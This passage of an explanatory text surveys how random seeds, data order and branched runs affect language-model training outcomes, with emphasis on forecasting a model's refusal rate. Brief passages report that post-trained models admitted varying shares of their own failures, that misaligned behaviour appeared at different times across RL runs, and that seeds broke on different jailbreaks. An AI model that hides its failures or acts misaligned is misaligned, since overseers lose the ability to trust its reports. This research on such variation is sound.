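This matters for the few estimates from recent recipes. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens three times, with different seeds for both the initial weights and the data order. Average scores on ten general tests were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent. Scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical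 one, were 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3. On BLiMP's quantifier section, which covers words such as "every" and "most", they were 77.8, 72.4 and 79.3. Each figure is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. Averaging reduces the noise between checkpoints but doesn't remove it, and scores on the quantifier section swung by several points between checkpoints.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether briefly training a model on artificial sequences of brackets first helps it learn better. For each of the three seeds, they compared a model with this warm-up to one without it. The warm-up raised the general average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one seed would have led to the same conclusion. Its effect on BLiMP was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points, so with a single seed they could have reported either a small harm or a small benefit. One recipe can thus be repeatable enough for one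 conclusion and too variable for another, so a developer can't apply an SD measured on general tests to refusals.

### Initial weights and data order

All ten 7-billion-parameter runs processed the same data in the same order. Another run of a recipe would normally shuffle the data afresh, so the spread among these ten may understate the variation a developer should expect. Measuring the size of any understatement would require varying the two sources of variation separately.

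In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) varied the initial weights and the data order, separately and together, training five models with 300 million parameters under each condition. Their software was deterministic, so hardware rounding differences did not contribute to the variation. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did.

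These differences in loss are tiny. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to models of several sizes. On that curve, a 300-million-parameter model has a loss of about 3.6, and doubling its size would lower the loss by a little under 0.09. That drop is roughly ten times the SD between seeds, so even one run at each size would usually show the benefit of the larger model.

If the initial weights and the data order contributed independently, their variances would add, and changing both would give an SD of about 0.0105. The observed SD is lower. This could be chance, with only five runs per condition, but it fits what Summers and Dinneen found in small networks, where almost any disturbance early in training was enough to produce most of the possible variation between runs. On this evidence, fixing the data order would hide little of that variation, since the SD with only the initial weights varying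 was just 7 percent below the SD with both varying.

There are two reasons not to rely on that figure. First, Kim and colleagues were studying a shortage of data, so their models went over the same 200 million tokens 16 times. In ordinary pretraining, a model sees most texts about once, and the shuffle also decides which texts come last. The earlier branching experiment showed that late data can affect refusals, although it changed the content of the data and not just its order. Second, loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas refusals may depend on a small part of the data.

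Van der Wal and colleagues released six more 160-million-parameter models, which would allow a similar comparison under more usual conditions. Three differ from the original model only in their data and three only in their initial weights.

### Runs that go wrong

A standard deviation describes ordinary variation between runs but is a poor guide to runs that go wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, although all the models were near chance on four of the eight tasks, so the agreement there means as little as it did for MMLU. But two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters ended with clearly worse scores than the rest.

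The researchers looked for outlier runs by checking, on the four tasks where the models did better than chance, for final scores more than two SDs from the average for that model size. Only two of the 50 runs, those with seeds 3 and 4, stood out. These were also the runs with loss spikes, and their accuracy dropped abruptly. Statistics computed from their weights had diverged from those of the other runs well before the scores fell.

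With so few runs, the two-SD rule could miss a moderately bad one, because a bad run widens the SD used to assess it. If two runs out of ten failed equally badly and the other eight were identical, the failures would lie almost exactly two SDs below the average.

Two failures in ten runs are also too few to establish a rate. The Wilson interval is about 6 to 51 percent. None of the 40 smaller runs stood out, but this does not establish that the risk grows with size, because developers of large models, such as DeepSeek, now watch for spikes and intervene. Nobody intervened in the 410-million-parameter runs.

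An average over seeds would describe neither the healthy runs nor the failed ones, as in the earlier example of runs that split between 30 and 90 percent refusals. A developer with one run gains more from knowing that a large loss spike is a warning sign, because she can check her own training log for one. If she finds one, she has good reason to distrust a forecast based on the shape of earlier, healthy runs.

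### Same scores, different answers

When two runs have the same accuracy, they may have answered the same questions correctly or quite different ones. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the answers are identical, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. On four-option questions with the answers spread evenly, chance agreement is 25 percent, so a kappa of 0.5 means the answers match on 62.5 percent of questions.

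Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model with the model of the same size trained from seed 0. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there for the remaining 130,000 steps. They think the models were all choosing the same wrong answers before they had learned much, so the early peak is probably not a sign of shared knowledge. Once the models began to learn, they settled on different answers.

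Each run did become more consistent with itself. A checkpoint's answers matched the same run's final answers with a kappa of around 0.5 until about step 10,000, 7 percent of the way through training, and agreement then rose until training ended. Before that step, a checkpoint predicted the finished model's individual answers only about as well as a finished model from another seed would have. Later checkpoints were better predictors, and they contain information about that run that no number of other seeds could provide.

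These models are small and get many questions wrong, and two models that are both wrong can still give different answers. Stronger models trained with a shared recipe might agree more often simply because they answer more questions correctly.

### When runs grow apart

Kappa registers only which answer a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that two models give to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

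KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the first and second models give to token s, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it grows when the second model gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the first. If the first model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. Swapping the two models gives 0.31, because the measure is not symmetrical.

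Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this divergence over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, using five of the ten Pythia runs at each size. They found four phases:

- Until about step 16, the models stay close together because they are all nearly untrained and spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary.
- From step 16 to about step 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each word is, regardless of context.
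- From step 256 to about step 2,000, they move sharply apart as they begin to use context.
- After step 2,000, they slowly come together again, at a pace that depends on their size.

The last phase starts at about the time the models get better at using distant context. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the internal mechanism for copying earlier patterns in a text, which forms at about this time, may also stabilise training, but their only evidence is that the two happen together.

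The loss fell throughout, even in the third phase, when the runs grew less alike. Runs can therefore have smooth, nearly identical loss curves while their models learn to predict text in different ways. The turbulent phases are short, though, and step 2,000 comes after 1.4 percent of training, long before most developers would attempt a forecast.

Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. If the trend continued to billions of parameters, large models trained from different seeds would resemble one another more than these small ones do. The 410-million-parameter sample included one of the two failed runs, seed 3, which is in 8 of the 20 ordered pairs. It probably raised the average divergence at that size, so the difference between larger and smaller models may be greater than it appears. Still, 410 million parameters is very small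 by current standards, and the test text was short. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that learning-rate warmup may have shaped the early phases. They found a similar fall and recovery in agreement on BLiMP's sentence pairs, and the later checkpoints of the MultiBERTs showed the same pattern.

The recovery was uneven across words. The models converged well on common tokens and grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but stayed further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the finished models differed more than the untrained ones had, since untrained networks all make similarly uninformed predictions.

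This may explain why kappa stayed flat while the KL divergence fell. Common words make up much of ordinary text, so they heavily influence an average over tokens, but the answer to a science question usually depends on less common words. Requests for help with unusual kinds of harm also depend on rare words and rare combinations of them, so two runs may treat such requests differently even if their average divergence is small.

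### What equal averages conceal

Larger models that do better than guessing also disagree on individual questions while their average accuracy stays steady. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models of five sizes with ten pretraining seeds each, then fine-tuned every model five times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Overall accuracy had an SD of only 0.2 to 0.3 points, but two models of the same size with different pretraining seeds disagreed on about 10 percent of the questions. This rate barely changed from the smallest size to the largest. Models that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning disagreed on 7 to 9 percent.

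The average score is steady across runs because the questions that only one run gets right tend to be roughly balanced by questions that only the other gets right. This balance depends on the mix of questions, so runs with similar scores on one test can score differently on another. Sellam and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned the MultiBERTs on the same kind of sentence task. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 90 percent of ordinary test questions. On sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, agreement fell to 82 percent, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds, a range that could not be seen in the ordinary test scores.

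Kim and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that models with almost equal losses can make different predictions. They averaged the predictions of several runs, which would gain nothing if the runs had all learned the same things. Combining three 300-million-parameter models lowered the loss from about 3.6 for one model to below 3.43, a gain about twenty times the SD of the loss between seeds. These runs probably differed more than usual because they trained repeatedly on a small dataset.

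In the refusal example, suppose two finished runs each refuse 85 percent of the 300 harmful requests and comply with the other 45. If their decisions agree with a kappa of 0.5, as the Pythia models' answers did, they will differ on about 38 requests, with each run complying with about 19 that the other refuses. Together they will comply with about 64 different requests. A forecast of 85 percent would be right for both runs, but a developer who tested the second run only on the first run's 45 failures would miss about two fifths of the second run's failures.

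Zhong and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' predictions along with the weights. A developer with a single run would also benefit from keeping the individual answers from each checkpoint. Without them, she can't tell whether a refusal rate that has levelled off means the model refuses the same requests at each checkpoint or different ones.

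## Abilities that some seeds learn and others do not

Suppose a developer trains many runs of one recipe, and 30 percent of them score 90 on a test while the other 70 percent score 5. This distribution is bimodal, meaning that it has two peaks. The mean is 30.5, which is far from any run's score. The SD is 39, so an interval of two SDs either side of the mean covers every possible score. A useful description gives the share of runs in each cluster and the typical score there, and the developer can't recover either from the mean and SD alone.

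A researcher with only a few runs may not notice that there are two clusters. Three runs will all land in the same cluster 37 percent of the time, nearly always the lower one, and she would then report a very small SD. Even with five runs, all of them land in the same cluster 17 percent of the time. Researchers need dozens or hundreds of runs to see the clusters clearly, which is practical only with small models.

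### Adding longer numbers than in training

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer from the last digit to the first and had markers showing which digits line up. The study used 200 seeds at each model size. A sum counted as correct only if every digit was right. Each model was scored on 64,000 sums, so question noise was at most 0.2 points.

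The smallest models all failed. At many of the larger sizes, the runs split into a cluster that got most sums wrong and another that got many right. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20 percent. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually, with one exception. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. If the share of successful runs rises from 45 to 55 percent, the most common score moves from one cluster to the other, even though each run's chance of success has risen by only ten percentage points.

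Comparisons across model sizes usually rely on one run per size. The resulting curve jumps wherever one run comes from the lower cluster and the next from the upper one. Zhao and colleagues showed this with a second task, counting from one number to another, for which they trained 250 seeds at each size. With seed 205, accuracy rose almost in a straight line as the models grew, while with seed 93 it jumped. (Reusing a seed at a different size does not produce related initial weights, so each curve is really a set of separate draws.)

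Averages over seeds were misleading in a different way. In the counting task, they made a moderate increase in network width look harmful. Mean accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks became wider, but the successful runs kept improving. The mean fell because fewer runs succeeded.

In the addition task, the upper cluster did appear suddenly, when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads (parts of the network that draw information from earlier tokens) per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so one failed run is weak evidence that a model is too small. In the plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, they advise against judging what a given size can do from a single model.

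### Two rules that fit the same examples

Clusters can also form when the training data fit two different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn English statements into questions, using 80 seeds per configuration. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, but in every training question, moving the first auxiliary gave the same result. The test used sentences on which the rules differ, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

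The training text also contained plain statements, and in one comparison 90 percent of these had a structure that favours the correct rule. Models with three layers clustered around 70 percent accuracy. With six layers, most seeds scored 100 percent and some scored 0. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but not all of them applied the same rule, so their accuracy varied more between seeds than that of the smaller models. Both rules give the right answer for nearly every familiar sentence, so a test made of such sentences would not have shown the difference.

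### Rebuilding the top of a trained model

To study a more capable model without pretraining it many times, Zhao and colleagues started from a pretrained half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They randomized the weights in its last attention layer and in its output layer, which converts the network's internal state into token probabilities. They then trained the whole network on mixtures of news text and exam questions from MMLU's training set, 80 times for each mixture, with new random weights each time.

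When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most models scored near 0 on MMLU. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so a score near 0 means that a model was not answering in the required format. With 10 percent exam questions, the models split into one cluster near 0 and another at 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all 80 models scored around 25 percent or better. The clusters therefore differed mainly in the ability to give a valid answer, and some models in the upper cluster did no better than guessing.

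The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached the upper cluster with the 10 percent mixture. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but it also went through the data five times, while the smaller model did so only twice, so the extra training may have contributed.

This method only approximates independent pretraining. The 80 models shared all the lower layers, which came from one full pretraining run, so they lacked any differences that normally arise in those layers and could be too similar. On the other hand, each model had only a short time to repair a damaged network on a narrow mixture of data, and the models in the lower cluster might have caught up with longer training. The experiment shows that random weights in a few layers can determine whether a model relearns a skill, but its success rates can't be applied to ordinary pretraining.

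### The same split in complete pretraining runs

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about pretraining. They tested checkpoints from van der Wal and colleagues' Pythia runs, which include ten seeds at each model size. In one task, the model read a string of tokens followed by the same string with its last token missing, and had to supply that token. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The successful runs learned it at very different points in training, though larger models tended to learn it earlier.

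Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token, from the first successful checkpoint and used them in the checkpoint before it. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the ability. The rest of the network was therefore nearly ready while the score was still very low, so a low score on such a task doesn't show how close a run is to learning it.

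Baherwani and colleagues tested each skill with a single prompt, and the timing varied between prompts for the same skill. A benchmark that averages hundreds of prompts would probably rise more smoothly. The skills were also basic, and the models were small.

Some of the failed runs may have ended too early. The Pythia runs stopped at step 143,000, so a run that would have learned the skill at step 150,000 counts as a failure. Whether a recipe has a bimodal outcome can therefore depend on how long training lasts.

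### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and the improvement could not have been foreseen from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has L tokens, the chance that the whole answer is right is roughly

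accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right independently with probability 0.90, it gets the whole answer right 1 percent of the time. At 0.98 this rises to 45 percent, and at 0.999 to 96 percent. Steady progress on single digits can look like a sudden breakthrough on whole sums. Similarly, runs with different seeds can have whole-sum accuracies bunched near 0 and 100 percent even if their error rates per digit differ only moderately and don't form clusters.

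Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores, which measure whether the answer matched exactly and whether the model chose the right option. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the arithmetic answers of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, they saw steady improvement rather than jumps. They tested only one run of each of four sizes of GPT-3, so their results provide little evidence about seeds. But Zhao and colleagues used the same two kinds of all-or-nothing score, so the objection applies to their accuracy figures too.

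Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, defended emergence with checkpoints from models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, accuracy stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The probability of the correct option followed the same pattern, although that measure has no threshold. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities, began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argued that a better Brier score does not always mean a model has improved at the task.

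Zhao and colleagues checked whether their clusters depended on the scoring method. For each sum in the addition test, they recorded the model's highest per-token loss, then averaged these over all the sums. This measure has no pass/fail threshold and, unlike accuracy, does not compound small errors over the length of the answer. The runs still formed two clusters at the sizes where they had done so when scored by accuracy.

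They also measured the rebuilt Qwen models' loss on MMLU and applied Hartigan's dip test to the results for the 10 percent mixture. The test finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The p-value was below 0.001, so a gap that large would be very unlikely if the true distribution had one peak. With the 5 percent mixture, models that had all scored near 0 on accuracy formed separate clusters when measured by loss, so the all-or-nothing accuracy score had hidden differences between seeds.

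*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this debate, also describes a study of several thousand models from public leaderboards in which none of the twelve benchmarks had a sharp transition. Individual runs could still have changed suddenly, because pooling many models smooths out their separate jumps, much as averaging over seeds does.

The results show that scoring can exaggerate a split between seeds but did not create the splits that Zhao and colleagues found. A developer who sees two clusters in accuracy should still check a continuous score before concluding that some runs lack the ability altogether.

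Pretraining loss would not have warned a forecaster that seeds would differ in ability. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed alike whatever their size, which suggests that loss determines ability. But across Zhao and colleagues' 80 seeds, the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, while MMLU results split into separate groups.

### Forecasting a probability

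In the opening example, 30 percent of runs end at 90 and the rest at 5. Suppose that two thirds of the successful runs learn the skill in the first half of training, and that each run scores near 5 until it does. Out of 100 runs, 20 will have learned the skill by the midpoint, 10 will learn it later and 70 never will. A run that still scores 5 at the midpoint is one of the remaining 80, so its chance of success is 10 in 80, or 12.5 percent.

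If she extends the flat curve to the end of training, she will forecast a score of 5. This forecast will be right seven times out of eight and wrong by 85 points otherwise. The formula from the worked forecast would also give it a narrow interval, because the scores so far have hardly varied. Forecasting the average outcome, about 16, would be wrong every time. A better forecast gives a 12.5 percent chance of a score of about 90 and an 87.5 percent chance of about 5. Once the skill appears, she can forecast a single score again. Baherwani and colleagues found their models did not lose a skill after learning it.

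She can't get these probabilities from her own curve. If she trains ten smaller models and three succeed, the Wilson interval for the success rate is about 11 to 60 percent. With 24 successes in 80 runs, it narrows to about 21 to 41 percent. She must then allow for the difference in size. This may be easier with success rates than with the scores of single runs, since Zhao and colleagues found that success rates changed more gradually with size. Models below the minimum capacity never succeed, though, so they can't show how often larger ones will.

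### Whether safety-relevant behaviour splits this way

No study has yet shown a safety-relevant behaviour splitting into two clusters across pretraining seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained with different seeds responded differently to prompts designed to defeat refusals, but the study had only three pretraining seeds per recipe, too few to reveal two clusters.

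Seeds can also matter a great deal in post-training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran one reinforcement-learning procedure 20 times from the same pretrained model. The resulting models admitted between 26 and 90 percent of their failures, with an SD of 18.5 points, about what an even spread over that range would produce. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), misaligned behaviour began at different times in different reinforcement-learning runs, which was visible in the separate curves but not in their average.

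The grammar experiment gives a reason to look for clusters in refusals. Safety training data might also be consistent with two rules, such as refusing requests that contain alarming words and refusing requests that would cause harm. The two rules would agree on most familiar examples, and which one a model learns could depend on the seed. If 30 percent of runs learned one rule and 70 percent the other, a set of ten pretraining runs would include at least two of each kind about 85 percent of the time.

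## Branched runs: when a run's outcome becomes settled

If the seed determines which of two rules a model learns, a forecaster needs to know whether that happens in the first hundredth of training or the last tenth. Complete reruns can't show the timing, because each one continues from any given checkpoint in only one way. In a branched run, the developer continues several copies of one checkpoint under conditions that differ in some chosen respect, then compares the finished models.

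To forecast her own run, she would give every copy a new shuffle of the remaining data and change nothing else. The spread of the final scores then estimates the variance still undecided at that checkpoint for her run. The second term in the law of total variance is the average of this quantity over many runs.

Suppose four copies of her halfway checkpoint finish with refusal rates of 83, 84, 86 and 87 percent, an SD of 1.8 points. Part of this is answer noise, which she can measure by testing one finished model several times. If answer noise has an SD of 1.2 points, the models themselves differ with an SD of about 1.4. The original run can serve as one of the four, so the other three take as much extra compute as one and a half full runs. Branching at the 90 percent mark would take only three tenths of a run, but she couldn't use those branches to measure the uncertainty of a forecast made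 at the midpoint.

### Image classifiers settle early

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this design on image classifiers. They trained a network to a chosen step, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random image order and random image alterations. They then compared the finished networks by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. Halfway along, each weight is the average of its values in the two networks.

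If the networks along the line make no more errors than the two at the ends, both copies are in the same region of good solutions, called a basin. If the error rises in between, a barrier separates them. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable from a given step if the barrier was below two percentage points.

Copies made before any training usually ended in different basins. For all but the smallest network, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But the networks soon became stable. Two small classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, did so after 1.5 and 3 percent of training, and two larger ones trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, did so after 16 and 20 percent.

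Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the small classifiers by restarting the learning-rate schedule and training every copy for the full number of steps, regardless of when it was made. The barriers hardly changed, so the pattern came from the network's state at the time of copying.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the experiment with more measurements. They found that small classifiers settled into a basin within the first two or three of 200 passes through the data. They also measured how often two finished copies gave a test image different labels, compared with how often they would if their errors were unrelated. This disagreement kept falling as they made the copies later in training, but copies in the same basin still disagreed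 on some images.

### The effect of one changed weight

In these experiments, new random events kept arriving after the copies separated. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, wanted to know how far training amplifies a single disturbance, so they removed all the others. Their procedure was:

1. Train a network to step t.
2. Copy it and add a small random change to the copy's weights.
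3. Finish training both networks on the same data in the same order, with software that makes every calculation repeatable.
4. Measure how far the two finished networks differ.

Without the change in step 2, the two networks came out identical. Their main measure of difference was the loss barrier:

barrier = max over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)]

Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of final weights, ℓ is the loss on the training data, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line between them. The first term is the loss of the blended network, and the other two give the linear interpolation between the two networks' losses. If the two networks have losses of 0.12 and 0.14, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.13, the barrier there is 1.13 − 0.13 = 1.00.

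A change applied at the start of training produced a large barrier even when it was only 0.01 percent of the size of the initial weights. When Kwok and colleagues altered just one weight out of about a million, the networks still ended in different basins. That change was well below the rounding differences of ordinary hardware, so it is unsurprising that Chang and colleagues saw two pretraining runs with the same seed drift slightly apart.

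The sensitivity faded quickly. The same small changes produced much lower barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them just 0.5 percent of the way through training. By the halfway point, a change had to be about 10 percent of the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training.

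Two copies could compute the same function and still have a barrier between them if their neurons were in a different order, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Kwok and colleagues reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could, but the barriers stayed as high as before. They concluded that the copies had probably learned different functions, though a better matching method might lower the barriers.

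A single disturbance gives a lower bound on what the developer wants to measure, because both copies process identical batches afterwards, whereas the rest of her own run contains thousands of random events. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that barriers were higher when the copies received different data orders for the rest of training.

### Whether distant weights mean different behaviour

The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate but can be a badly misleading measure of how much two branches differ. Kwok and colleagues took a classifier already trained on one set of images, changed a copy slightly, and trained both on a second set. The final distance was about 40 and the barrier was zero, whether the change was 0.001 percent or 1 percent of the size of the initial weights. Almost all of the distance came from the training after the change, and it did not mean that the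 two networks had found different solutions.

Frankle and colleagues had similarly found that copies of ResNet-20 made after it became stable still ended up separated by more than half the distance the network travelled over all of training.

In small image classifiers trained from scratch, larger distances went with higher barriers. But in BERT models that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned on language tasks, the two had little or no relation. Barriers were more closely related to differences in the networks' internal responses to the same inputs, so they are a better guide than distance to how the networks function.

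Two finished copies with no barrier between them can still behave differently. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images on which two copies disagreed, and found that the number stayed about the same however late they made the copies and had no relation to the barriers. In networks from which they had removed most of the weights, disagreement did fall as barriers disappeared. Their result for full networks conflicts with that of Fort and colleagues, who found that disagreement fell steadily as the copies were made later. The two groups used different training schedules, and only Fort and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, which may explain part of the conflict.

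A developer who wants to predict refusals therefore can't rely much on the basin being settled, because two branches in one basin may refuse different requests, and possibly different numbers of them. She has to run the refusal test on the finished branches, which is also much simpler than interpolating between billions of weights.

### Language models in the middle of a run

Image classifiers train on the same few pictures many times, so their early settling may not carry over to language models. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with 77 million parameters during a run of 5,000 steps. At several checkpoints they copied the model, changed the copy's weights by a nominal 0.00001, and continued training both versions on identical batches.

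After 200 more steps from step 2,000, the two versions had nearly the same loss, but their most likely next token differed in 35.7 percent of cases. When they generated text by always choosing the most likely token, only 0.8 percent of their texts were identical. On 200 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56 percent. PIQA has two options per question, so 14 answers must have changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right.

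The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the 200 answers. Sensitivity was therefore high in the middle of the run and low towards the end, but the loss fell smoothly and didn't reflect this difference. In runs with two other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints came at steps 1,500 and 3,500, and the response at step 3,500 was only about a quarter as strong. The timing of the sensitive period therefore varies between runs of the same recipe, so a developer can't use an earlier run to locate it.

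These results should not worry developers of large models too much. Liu, Xie and colleagues repeated the test on an already pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 2.3 percent of its most likely tokens changed, along with about 1 percent or fewer of its benchmark answers. That model was both larger and much further through training, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference explains the smaller effect. The branches also ran for at most 2,000 steps, so they show how fast two versions separate, not how far apart they would be at the end of training.

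Most training software keeps a running record of recent weight adjustments and uses it to set the size and direction of the next one. When Liu, Xie and colleagues changed this record slightly and left the weights alone, the copies separated about as far as they did after a change to the weights. A developer who restarts from saved weights without the record therefore also disturbs training, and her branches may differ from the run she is trying to forecast.

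Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied the timing more systematically in small models that predict text one character at a time. They branched models at various points with new data orders, then measured the copies' disagreement by how far the loss of their pooled predictions fell below their average individual loss. Disagreement shrank as a power law as the copies shared more of their training. A power law has no threshold, so the predictions in these models settled gradually, without the sudden commitment to a basin.

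Branches are poor substitutes for separate runs. Late branches share nearly all of their training history, so they will agree much more closely than two runs that start from different weights. They help a developer forecast the run she has, but she would be far too confident if she relied on their agreement to forecast her next run.

### The last tenth of a run

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, came closest to the experiment the imagined developer needs. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. To see how much its scores depended on chance, they finished the run three times from the checkpoint at 90 percent of training, each time with different documents from the same collection. The table shows the final scores in percent on three of their ten tests, and the average over all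 ten.

| | First ending | Second ending | Third ending | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 64.8 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 0.9 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 75.1 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | 74.3 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 0.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 55.7 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 0.1 |

The average is steadier than most of the single tests because gains on some offset losses on others. If the ten tests varied independently with the SDs that Gao and colleagues measured, their average would have an SD of about 0.16 points, close to the observed 0.1. A refusal rate is a single test, so the larger single-test SDs are a better guide to how much it might vary. All of these SDs are very rough because they come from only three endings.

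Gao and colleagues offered the low SD of the average as evidence that their other comparisons, which used one run each, were reliable. This evidence is weaker than they suggested, because all three endings share the initial weights and the first 144 billion tokens, so the spread excludes any differences that chance would have produced by then. Their main result, a one-point gain on the same average from adding web addresses to the training text, is ten times the SD between endings. However, it should be compared with the SD between complete runs, which they did not measure. As a rough guide, the three complete runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues had an SD of about 0.25 points on a different set of ten tests.

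The experiment is encouraging for forecasting, though. A developer at the 90 percent mark of a similar run could expect chance to move her final average very little, but she would still have to allow for the change that all three endings shared. The finished models resembled one another more than they resembled the checkpoint they came from. The original run's average was 55.0 at the 90 percent checkpoint and rose to between 55.5 and 55.7 in every ending. On CommonsenseQA, the checkpoint scored 60.6, at least 2.5 points below each final score. Some of that gap was probably jitter, since the previous checkpoint had scored 62.8.

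The full run took 1,536 hours of processor time. Two extra endings would have taken about 300 hours, compared with about 3,000 for two extra full runs.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

The evidence so far suggests that a run's outcome becomes more settled as training goes on. But a model that is stable during pretraining can be unstable during post-training.

Kwok and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning MultiBERT checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 on several language tasks, with and without a small change to the weights. On two of the tasks, the barriers were highest for the last checkpoint. On one of these, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, models fine-tuned from the last checkpoint were also the most accurate, at 91 percent compared with 84 percent from the first. Longer pretraining therefore improved accuracy on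 this task but made the solution that fine-tuning reached depend more on chance.

When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with about one billion parameters on school mathematics problems, checkpoints from later in its 3 trillion tokens of pretraining also led to higher barriers. In small image classifiers, by contrast, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues suspect that very long pretraining fits a language model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. Each of their fine-tuning results averages only two runs.

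The imagined developer gives every checkpoint a brief post-training before she tests it. If her model behaves like these, random variation in that step could affect the late points on her curve more than the early ones, even though she hopes the later points are more reliable. This is only a possibility, because the evidence is about barriers rather than refusal rates. She can check it with fairly little compute by post-training one early and one late checkpoint several times each and comparing how much their refusal rates vary.

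### Changing the last data on purpose

In the experiments so far, the copies differed by chance or by a disturbance meant to imitate chance. *Similar Models Learn Differently* deliberately changed the content of the data, comparing branches that received web text late in training with branches that received safety text. Any consistent difference between these branches is therefore an effect of the data, not seed noise.

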